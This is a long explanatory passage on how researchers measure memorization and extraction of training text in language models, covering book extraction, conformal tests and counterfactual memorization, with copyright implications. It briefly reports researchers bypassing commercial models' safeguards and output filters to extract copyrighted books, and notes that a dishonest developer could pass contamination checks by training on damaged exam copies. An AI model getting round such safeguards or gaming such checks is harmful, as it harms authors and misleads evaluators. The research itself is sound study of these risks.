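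For each book, they took 100-token passages starting every ten characters and computed the probability of each passage's 50-token suffix. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one extractable suffix, which they call the book's extraction coverage. The table gives this coverage at two suffix-probability thresholds for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs. All three models' training data included Books3.

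| Model | Harry Potter, p ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, p ≥ 50% | Sandman Slim, p ≥ 1% | Sandman Slim, p ≥ 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorized more than any other model in the study, but its coverage was still below 2 percent for most of the books. However, it had memorized nearly all of the Harry Potter novel and Orwell's *1984*, and about half of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had coverage of only 3.9 and 5.8 percent for *The Alchemist*.

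Popular books tended to have higher coverage, perhaps because people quote them across the web, so models train on the same passages many times. Models from different companies often shared the same memorized passages. The seven largest models, for example, had all memorized two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that contain famous quotations. A model could have memorized these without training on the novel. But popularity can't be the whole explanation, because Meta trained successive versions of Llama on Books3, and the newer versions generally memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Developers' training choices evidently matter too, although the study does not identify which ones.

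The coverage test prompts the model with the book's own text for every passage, so high coverage does not show that a user without the book could obtain it. The researchers therefore tried to recover the Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B without this help. They gave the model the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, using its own earlier output as the prompt. The only other text they supplied was the chapter headings, which they inserted whenever the model stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Most of the differences were minor ones in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

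### Books from commercial models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their main models, and they add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025 by giving each one a sentence or two from the start of a book and then repeatedly asking it to continue.

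The team did not have access to token probabilities, so they compared the combined output with the book. They looked for long stretches of matching words in the same order, joined stretches separated by only a few words, and kept the results that contained at least 100 matching words. The total, divided by the length of the book, is the near-verbatim recall. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

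| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening when asked, but the team had to bypass safeguards to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to do so. The team later had to get around a filter on Gemini's output as well.

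The Harry Potter results are unusually high. The team tried 11 books still in copyright, and in most experiments recall was 10 percent or less. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered only one other copyrighted book almost in full, *1984*. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. But a low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words.

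The table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team tuned the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible. The Claude run also cost about 120 dollars, while the Gemini run cost less than three.

We also can't assume that the figures hold for later models, since companies change both the training data and the safeguards. Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface by the end of November 2025. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that they recovered up to 85 to 90 percent of some books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Cooper (2026) rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* because it combines matches as short as five words.

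### Average rates and single works

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it contains almost all of *1984*. Defendants in copyright suits, who have called memorization a rare "bug", can cite low average rates, while plaintiffs can cite the near-complete copy of *1984*.

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 of the 200,000 books in full and nothing of the others. If the books are equally long, its average rate is 0.5 percent. A model that has memorized half a percent of every book has the same average, even though it contains no more than a page or two of any one book. A developer can use the average to check whether a new training method reduces copying overall, but an author can learn almost nothing from it about a particular book.

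Generalizing from a chosen work to the whole training set is just as risky. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, which was sensible for testing whether extraction from commercial models is possible at all. Their results therefore don't show how much of a typical book the commercial models contain.

The choice of sample matters even within a single study. Carlini and colleagues reported that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 65 percent of the passages in a sample they had deliberately filled with texts that occur many times in The Pile. When they drew passages at random, the model reproduced about 7 percent, even though the prompts were twice as long. GPT-2, which was not trained on The Pile, completed about 2 percent of those random passages. From this comparison, the team estimated that at least 1 percent of The Pile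 was extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2.

### What a failed attempt can show

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than ten thousand training passages from the model behind ChatGPT for about 200 dollars. The attack that had worked on the open models produced hardly any training text, so the model appeared to have memorized almost nothing. Once they bypassed its safeguards, it produced training text 150 times as often. The safeguards had changed how the model responded to prompts but had not removed the stored text from its weights.

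GPT-4.1's low score for Harry Potter has the same weakness. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the experiment could not reach the other chapters. Ahmed and colleagues found that starting again from the openings of later chapters could extract more memorized text.

Repeated failures put an upper limit on p, the probability of success. If p were 1 percent, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time. So after 300 failures we can be fairly confident that p is below 1 percent, and after n failures that it is below about 3/n. But this limit applies only to the prompt and decoding settings tested. Failures when prompting GPT-2 with "3.14159", for example, would not limit the probability of success with "pi is 3.14159".

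With an open-weight model, researchers can compute p directly, so they don't risk stopping too early, but the result still depends on the prompt they choose. For *Beloved*, the coverage from Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. But in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which the same model had mostly memorized, some long sections stayed below the threshold at every prefix length tested. This is better evidence that the model had not memorized those sections than a chatbot's refusal would be, though an even longer prefix might still recover some of the missing text.

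## When does reproducing a text show that the model memorized it?

A model that reproduces a long passage from its training data may have memorized it, or may be able to predict it from other things it has learned. Most studies of extraction treat a long exact match as proof of memorization, because a model wouldn't produce 50 exact tokens of a news article by luck. Researchers can test for the other explanation by deleting the text from the training data, training a new model, and checking whether it still produces the text.

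### Deleting the text and training again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, each on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages exactly. The team deleted these passages wherever they occurred in the training data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on the rest.

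The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted passages, or roughly 60,000. The share was similar for all four model sizes.

This deletion removed only exact 50-token matches, so a copy with one changed word stayed in the data. The team therefore tried stricter rules, deleting any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages. The strictest rule required only five shared tokens in a row, so it could delete a stretch just for containing a common phrase. The retrained model still completed about 1 percent of the passages.

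To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving passages, and found near-duplicates of every one. As the rules became stricter, the surviving passages changed from texts such as famous quotations to patterns that are easy to continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Other models trained on different data could also complete a growing share of the surviving passages. The team found no "creative generalization", meaning completing a passage without either piecing it together from similar texts or continuing a recognizable pattern.

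The 40 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model reproduces text it has never seen in any form. Near-duplicates probably explain most of the difference between 40 and 1 percent, but perhaps not all of it, because the strictest rule also deleted many passages from which a model could have learned common phrases. The experiment used small models and suffixes half the usual length, so the percentages may differ for large models and the usual 50-token suffixes.

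Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the effect with a different model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. To save money, they ran ten experiments in one training run, after checking that the experiments barely affected one another. In the replication, the model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences, although it had never seen them verbatim. Because these sequences were chosen for the experiment, the percentage doesn't show that the effect is more common than Liu and colleagues found.

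### Teaching a model a text it never sees

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to produce the effect on purpose. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a Google blog post about the Willow quantum computing chip. They created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text and briefly trained existing models on them.

One method replaced some of the tokens in each version with random ones. Even when about half of the tokens were random, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original text word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked well, because unusual capitals change how a word is split into tokens. Cutting the text into short pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed.

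None of the damaged versions shared a long run of tokens with the original, so a search for overlapping text would classify the original as a non-member of the training data. But the experimenters needed the whole text to make the damaged versions, and the model learned the text from those versions. Liu and colleagues conclude that overlap is an inadequate definition of membership. This matters beyond copyright because developers also use overlap to check whether exam questions leaked into their training data. OpenAI looked for shared stretches of 50 characters when it tested GPT-4, and Meta looked for eight shared tokens with Llama 3. A dishonest developer could train a model on damaged versions of the exam and still pass the check.

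### A baseline from unseen text

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper and colleagues interpret both Liu et al. and Morris et al. as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They object that neither group removed near-duplicates from the texts it treated as non-members of the training data. If a model completes a deleted passage because it trained on a copy with one word changed, it has memorized the passage, so the case doesn't show that extraction is unreliable.

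The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Liu and colleagues report that the passages a model can complete are mostly ones it trained on, and they trace the exceptions to near-duplicates and simple patterns. Liu's team mainly objects to defining membership by overlap, and Cooper's team also rejects a definition that requires an exact match.

Cooper's team also criticizes researchers who claim too much, for example by counting very short matches as extraction. To avoid both errors, they recommend a matched comparison. The non-members set a baseline, and only a result above it is evidence of memorization.

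An extreme case shows why the baseline matters. The team gave 50-token passages from Wikipedia to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version of the open model OLMo 2 that follows instructions, and asked it to repeat them. It correctly repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages written after its training data ended. The model was copying from the prompt, as ChatGPT had done with the *Star Trek* monologue and the parody, so the 70.1 percent figure is not evidence that it had memorized most of Wikipedia.

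In their attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues used only short prompts to avoid giving the answer away. Comparing matched texts from inside and outside the training data makes this restriction unnecessary, because a prompt that gives the answer away does so for both.

Less obvious cases can mislead in the same way. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a search finds a shorter string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model produce it. Cooper's team applied a slightly relaxed version of this test to Llama 2 13B. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" counted as memorized because a 14-token prompt produced the 17-token line. But a 22-token prompt also produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. That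 prompt contained several words of the remark. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test isn't enough to show it.

### The conformal test

How far above the baseline does a result have to be? *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* answers with a conformal test, a statistical method that relies only on how scores rank against one another. It works as follows:

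1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates, and a number N of controls. The controls are non-members selected in the same way as the candidates, with the same source, format and length.
2. Decide on the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the score. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to the true suffix. Also choose a target false-positive rate α, which is how often the test may declare a non-member memorized.
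3. Score the controls and candidates in exactly the same way.
4. Calculate a p-value for each candidate s:

   p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

5. Declare the candidate memorized if p(s) is at most α. Otherwise, make no claim.

Suppose there are 5,000 controls and α is 0.1 percent. The p-value is then low enough only if the numerator is 5 or less, so at most four controls may score at least as high as the candidate. The candidate therefore has to score higher than the fifth-highest control, whose score is the threshold.

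To see why this limits false positives, suppose that the candidate is really a non-member, selected in the same way as the controls. Its score is then just one more draw from the same source, and it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1 percent. In general, if K is α(N + 1) rounded down to a whole number, then:

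P(a non-member is declared memorized) ≤ K/(N + 1) ≤ α

Tied scores can only make false positives rarer. The argument holds for any distribution of scores, which is useful because nobody knows how a model's probabilities for unseen text are distributed.

With 5,000 controls, the lowest false-positive rate the test can guarantee is 1/5,001, or about 0.02 percent. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls researchers might have drawn. With a target of 0.1 percent, the true rate for a particular set will usually be between 0.03 and 0.2 percent. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 non-members at that target should expect about five false positives.

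### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

The team tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
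| --- | --- | --- |
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the 10-token suffixes of 377 of the 5,000 members and 91 of the controls. The false-positive rate is (91 + 1)/5,001, or 1.84 percent, about a quarter of the rate for members. A researcher who tested only members would have attributed all 377 matches to memorization. The comparison doesn't show which of the 377 were merely predictable.

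Even shorter matches are worse evidence. The false-positive rate was about 22 percent for three-token suffixes. This supports Cooper's objection to the figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which included matches as short as five words.

At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 members and one control. That control contained text from before the cutoff, so the false-positive rate in the table is probably an overestimate.

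The lower half of the table uses the probability of the suffix instead of greedy decoding. Many 10-token suffixes are easy to guess, so the model must assign one a probability close to 1 before that counts as evidence of memorization. For 50-token suffixes, a probability of about one in 110,000 is enough. The common threshold of 0.1 percent is therefore stricter than necessary for long Wikipedia passages and much too lenient for short ones.

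The calibrated memorization rate in the last row is the share of members above the threshold minus the share of non-members expected above it:

calibrated memorization rate = share of members above the threshold − false-positive rate

Psychologists make a similar correction in recognition tests when they subtract how often people call new items old. The model reproduced short suffixes ten times as often as long ones, but after this correction the long ones provide evidence of memorization for more than twice as many passages.

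The correction also helps answer the objection that larger models reproduce more text only because they are better at predicting English. Each model has its own threshold, which is higher for models that predict unseen text better. With a slightly different decoding method and a false-positive rate of about 0.08 percent, the calibrated rate was 2.74 percent for OLMo 2 7B, 3.68 percent for 13B and 3.70 percent for 32B. With a more lenient false-positive rate of 1 percent, the calibrated rates were 7.62, 9.08 and 11.38 percent. So memorization increased with size, though the stricter test could not distinguish between the two largest models.

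The results are sensitive to a few bad controls. The team found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the calibrated rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest possible threshold.

### Books and their sequels

The conformal test doesn't apply to a single book, because a single book can't be treated as a random sample from a larger population. The team instead compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with books the same authors published after the training data ended. They scored overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout each pair of books and set the threshold at the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

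The later book could also contain old text. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". A single well-known quotation could push the threshold close to 1, so the team removed passages they could trace to earlier sources.

| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
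| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

Only one suffix in *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, scored above the threshold, although Llama had trained on this book as well.

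This comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent draws and the threshold depends on a single passage in a single control book. A different control could easily have given a threshold a thousand times higher or lower. But the last column suggests that this would not change the results much, since most of the passages that clear the threshold do so by a factor of at least 100,000.

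Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be evidence when the passage is 50 tokens long, because it corresponds to an average of about 38 percent per token (a geometric mean). No 50-token passage of Dan Brown's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* was more predictable than that. The model must therefore have learned something about the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that score higher.

That is still a long way from being able to recite them. By the formula for repeated tries, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 percent confidence, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The team therefore proposes to call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it clears the threshold and a user could obtain it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies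 verbatim, or 18.7 percent if up to five token changes are allowed.

So the same experiment supports two very different claims about how much of the novel is in the model. The 68.5 percent figure covers every passage for which the experiment found specific information in the model, including many that the model could never reproduce in practice. The 12.3 percent figure is closer to what most people would call a copy.

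### What counts as a copy in court

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI companies of infringing copyright. If a model's weights contain a copy of a book in the legal sense, making or downloading the model is an infringement unless a defence such as fair use applies. This is true even if nobody ever asks the model for the book. If the model only holds information from which it can sometimes generate the text, the output may infringe but the model probably does not.

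In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. That decision is under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. US courts have not decided the question.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by asking how easy it is to get the model to output the work. Llama 3.1 70B reliably generates the first Harry Potter novel from a few opening words, so a court would probably find that it contains a copy. The same model produces hardly any of *Sandman Slim* even after thousands of attempts, so a court would probably find no copy of that book.

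The hard cases are works that appear in perhaps one output in a thousand. Lemley and Cooper accept that the model has memorized such a work but doubt that it would count as a copy under US law, which requires a copy to be fixed "for a period of more than transitory duration". The other 999 outputs were not stored in the model in advance, so it is hard to argue that the thousandth was. But they also note that each of the other 999 might have a probability of only one in a hundred million, which would make the memorized output far more likely than any of them.

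Whether a text counts as memorized may also depend on the search method. If a passage has a probability of only 0.1 percent but no other continuation is more probable, a beam search can retrieve it every time. In the experiment on *The Da Vinci Code*, such a search recovered 10.4 percent of the book verbatim with about as much computation as 20 random samples, including passages that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed. If the legal test is ease of extraction, a better search method could make a lawful model infringing without changing its weights.

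Lemley and Cooper themselves find this approach unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

### Near-duplicates, poor controls and missed copies

Cooper's team counts a text as a member if the training data contains a sequence within a chosen number of changes from it. This covers copies with a few different words, but not the damaged texts that Liu and colleagues created. If every version of a text in the training data had half of its tokens replaced, the text would be a non-member under a tolerance of five changes in 50 tokens, even though the model learned it only from those versions. Liu and colleagues doubt that any measure of distance can solve this problem, because the definition ignores what the training data as a whole reveals about a text.

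If the aim is to find out where a model got a passage, it seems sensible to call the passage memorized whenever the model learned it from versions of it, however damaged. This works for the Willow blog post, where every version came from one original, but less well for stock phrases such as the warning about cone snails, which may occur in hundreds of slightly different entries.

Good controls may also be impossible to find. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so researchers testing for memorization of his Sherlock Holmes stories would have to use recent mysteries by other authors, or English prose in general, as controls. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* recommends disclosing such compromises and, where possible, using a stricter threshold. Controls that include old text will make the threshold too high, and the test will miss some memorized passages. The threshold will be too low,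 causing too many false positives, if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates. That could happen even with Wikipedia, because entries from 2024 may describe people and events absent from the model's training data.

The choice of candidate can cause a similar problem. Suppose someone notices that a model can continue a passage of Roman numerals and tests that passage against 5,000 random Wikipedia controls. Few or none of the controls will be number sequences, so the passage will easily pass the threshold, even if the model never saw it and can continue the sequence by counting. The test's guarantee covers only candidates selected in the same way as the controls, so the test can be wrong about a passage that someone picked because it looked suspicious. The right controls would be other number sequences, but to choose them, the researcher already needs some idea of how the model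 might have produced the passage without memorizing it.

The test limits false positives but doesn't measure how many memorized passages it misses. A passage that fails might pass with a different prompt. A short passage may also fail because similar unseen text is just as easy to predict, even if the model has stored every word. The calibrated rate is therefore a lower bound on memorization if the controls are well matched. For the same reason, the result for *Killer Instinct* doesn't prove that Llama 3.1 70B retained nothing from the book.

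## What does counterfactual memorization measure?

The conformal test evaluates a training text by comparing it with other texts. A more direct method compares models trained with the text to models trained without it. The difference in their performance on the text is its counterfactual memorization. The idea comes from research on programs that classify images, where it helped explain why accurate classifiers memorize so much.

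### Why an accurate model may need to memorize

Image classifiers typically reproduce 95 to 100 percent of their training labels, including many that are wrong, even when they classify only 50 to 80 percent of new pictures correctly. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that fitting the training labels this closely, which textbooks treat as a fault, can be necessary. The argument applies to data with a long tail, in which many kinds of example are each rare but together make up a large share of the whole.

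Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures includes one kiwi, and nothing in the other pictures suggests that a kiwi is a bird. A classifier can then get the label right only by memorizing it. Memorizing it will help with later kiwis if about one picture in 50,000 shows a kiwi, but it is useless if this is an unusual picture whose like will never appear again. The classifier can't tell which from a single example, so if it memorizes the useful rare examples, it will have to memorize useless ones too.

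Feldman calculated the cost of not doing so. Let α be the share of all examples that belong to a given kind, and n the number of training examples. If a kind occurs exactly once in training, its expected share is:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here E is an average over the possible values of α. Each one-off example that the learner gets wrong raises its expected error rate by at least τ₁. Feldman's illustration has 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. τ₁ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to memorize them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above that of the best possible learner, which is wrong about 15 percent of the time if there are ten equally common labels.

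All this assumes that the learner can't infer a rare example's label from the other examples. A classifier that had learned enough about beaks and feathers to recognize unfamiliar birds could label a kiwi correctly without memorizing it.

### Removing the memorized pictures

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real pictures in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of classifiers, each on a random 70 percent of a collection of pictures. For each picture, they compared how often the classifiers trained with it and those trained without it labeled it correctly.

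In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32 percent of the pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all from the training data lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of random pictures were removed. So the memorized pictures were slightly more useful than average.

A second test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, gives stronger support. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which training on a memorized picture raised accuracy on a particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test pictures, 774 of which depended on a single training picture. When they removed the training pictures in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent, and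 the affected pictures accounted for almost the whole drop. We would expect this if the classifier learns about one rare kind of picture from each memorized example and little else.

Some of this benefit is an artifact, because when the effect was above 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of those pairs showed similar things without coming from the same set of photographs.

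The results also suggest that limiting memorization, for example to protect privacy, will reduce accuracy most for groups that are rare in the training data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### From labels to texts

A language model has no labels to memorize, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured how well a model predicts a whole document. They were thinking of a distinction from psychology, between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general knowledge. They wanted a score that would pick out the episodic kind. For a document x, it is:

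mem(x) = mean performance on x of models trained with x − mean performance on x of models trained without x

Performance is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable choice is correct, given the true preceding text. If models trained with a document get 80 percent of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30 percent, the score is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. A score of 0.50 doesn't mean a model could recite half the document, because the test supplies the correct preceding text at every step.

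Training a separate set of models for each document would be hopeless with millions of documents. The solution is to train each model on a random subset and reuse all the models for every document. Here is an invented example with four models and two documents, A and B:

| | Trained on A? | Accuracy on A | Trained on B? | Accuracy on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | yes | 0.82 | yes | 0.62 |
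| Model 2 | yes | 0.78 | no | 0.61 |
| Model 3 | no | 0.31 | yes | 0.60 |
| Model 4 | no | 0.29 | no | 0.59 |

For document A, we compare models 1 and 2 with models 3 and 4, which gives 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. For document B, we compare models 1 and 3 with models 2 and 4, which gives 0.61 − 0.60 = 0.01. We could score a third document without training any more models.

Four models would be far too few in practice. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights, and the resulting differences between models can easily hide the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 did not. To check that 400 was enough, the team ranked the documents using separate, smaller groups of models. With 96 models per group, the rankings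 already agreed closely.

### Which texts score high

The three collections were RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles). The team used the first 2.1 million documents of each and models with about 112 million parameters. These are some of the scores from RealNews:

| Document | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Report on job discrimination, entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
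| Page partly in Arabic | 0.58 |
| Recipe for pork and vegetable soup | 0.58 |
| News story about a suspended Texas student | 0.28 |
| Notice about new stock options, written from a template | 0.04 |

Documents with unusual formats, such as lists, tables and mixed languages, scored highest, followed by reports of specific events. Texts written from a template scored low. On Wikipedia, for example, these included entries that each describe a place in Virginia as "an unincorporated community" in some county.

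The hardest documents, such as badly garbled text, also scored low because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly. A document scores high only if it is hard to predict from other documents but a model can still learn it.

We can work out the average score from the models' overall accuracy. On RealNews, they correctly predicted 47.6 percent of the tokens in documents they had trained on and 31.1 percent in new ones. A document left out of a model's training data is new to that model, so the average score must be about the difference between these two accuracies, or 0.165.

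That figure would probably be lower for a typical large language model. The team trained each model on its documents 60 times, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes. Memorization grew steadily with the number of passes, and developers of large models usually make only one or a few.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document improved predictions of another. An article about a book by the former Pope Benedict had a memorization score of 0.165, and training on it raised accuracy on a nearly identical article from another website by 0.121. The largest effects were all between near-copies, and weaker ones were often between reports of the same event. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 had much less effect on other documents, perhaps because many of them were low-quality text.

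These results support Feldman's theory less clearly than the image experiments do. Memorized pictures often helped models classify different pictures of similar things, while memorized documents mainly helped models predict other versions of the same documents. However, the language models were small, and the documents used to test for this benefit may have included few that could show it.

### What the subtraction removes

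Extraction tests have no baseline of this kind. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that counting every extracted passage as memorized means assuming that a model trained without the passage would never produce it. This assumption is reasonable for long and complex passages but not for short or simple ones. The retraining experiment of Liu and colleagues showed that it can fail even for passages of moderate length.

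The subtraction removes whatever a model could have predicted from the rest of its training data. If models trained on a list of consecutive numbers predict 95 percent of its tokens correctly, and models not trained on it predict 94 percent, the list scores only 0.01, though an extraction test could well count it as memorized.

Counterfactual memorization also gives low scores to text that the model memorized from another copy. If fifty websites publish the same press release, a model trained without one of the copies will learn the text from the others. About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had near-duplicates in the collection, and those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). Extraction rates, by contrast, rise with repetition. A low score therefore means that training on that one document made little difference, and the model may still be able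 to recite the text.

Each score is an average over many training runs, so it describes a way of training models rather than any particular model, as Lesci and colleagues note. A novelist can't use it to find out how much of a novel is in Llama 3.1 70B. That would require knowing how this particular model would have turned out without the novel.

### The cost of retraining

Llama 3.1 70B has about 600 times as many parameters as the models Zhang and colleagues trained, so almost no one could train hundreds of versions of it to score its training data.

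Even when training takes less compute, studies have to limit how many models they train. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applies the score to reward models, which developers train on people's preferences between answers. Its experiments left out each preference only five times, which may have made the estimates very noisy. *TRAP* (2026) describes the smallest version, with two models, each trained on one half of the data, so that for any text, one of the models was trained without it. The comparison is correct on average but unreliable for a single text, because it includes chance differences between the two training runs.

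Another approach is to calculate, without retraining, how a model's weights would change if a text were missing from the training data. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) used this method, known as influence functions, for the first test of Feldman's theory on language tasks. The usual formula assumes that training has fully converged and that the loss function is bowl-shaped. Lesci and colleagues warn that language models typically meet neither condition, so the estimates can be badly biased.

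As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained one classifier on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole classifier, but it found only 38 pictures with scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099. The other layers had already trained on every picture, including the ones meant to be left out, and a baseline is of little use if its model has already memorized the example.

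### The prior-aware metric

The metric of Tiwari and colleagues, introduced earlier, avoids retraining altogether. In practice, they count a suffix s with prefix p as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / v > n

Here v is the average probability of s after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The value of m was 1 percent for four-token names and 0.01 percent for 50-token suffixes. The team set n by averaging the ratio over stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon".

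In their tests on OPT and LLaMA, the metric rejected a larger share of names than of any other type of suffix. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had one of the lowest ratios and "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" one of the highest. The team also tested 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge, each occurring only once in the training data. About 40 percent of those that passed the first condition failed the second, so even a passage that occurs only once can have a fairly common continuation.

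To check the ratio against retraining, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 passages from Wikipedia articles, each ending in a name. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the full data and then retrained it without each passage in turn. The correlation between the ratio and the counterfactual score, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.71. Squaring this gives 0.50, so the ratio accounts for about half of the variation in the counterfactual scores.

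Another check used more than 350 models trained on data with different mixtures of exact copies and altered versions of a target sentence. The ratio and the counterfactual score again rose together. But each data point was averaged over 25 models, which hides errors in individual cases.

These checks support using the ratio to rank passages, as Tiwari and colleagues recommend. They give less support to the claim that most extractable passages aren't memorized, because that claim depends on the cutoff n, which neither check tested. Setting the cutoff with stock phrases also assumes that models generalize such phrases rather than memorize them.

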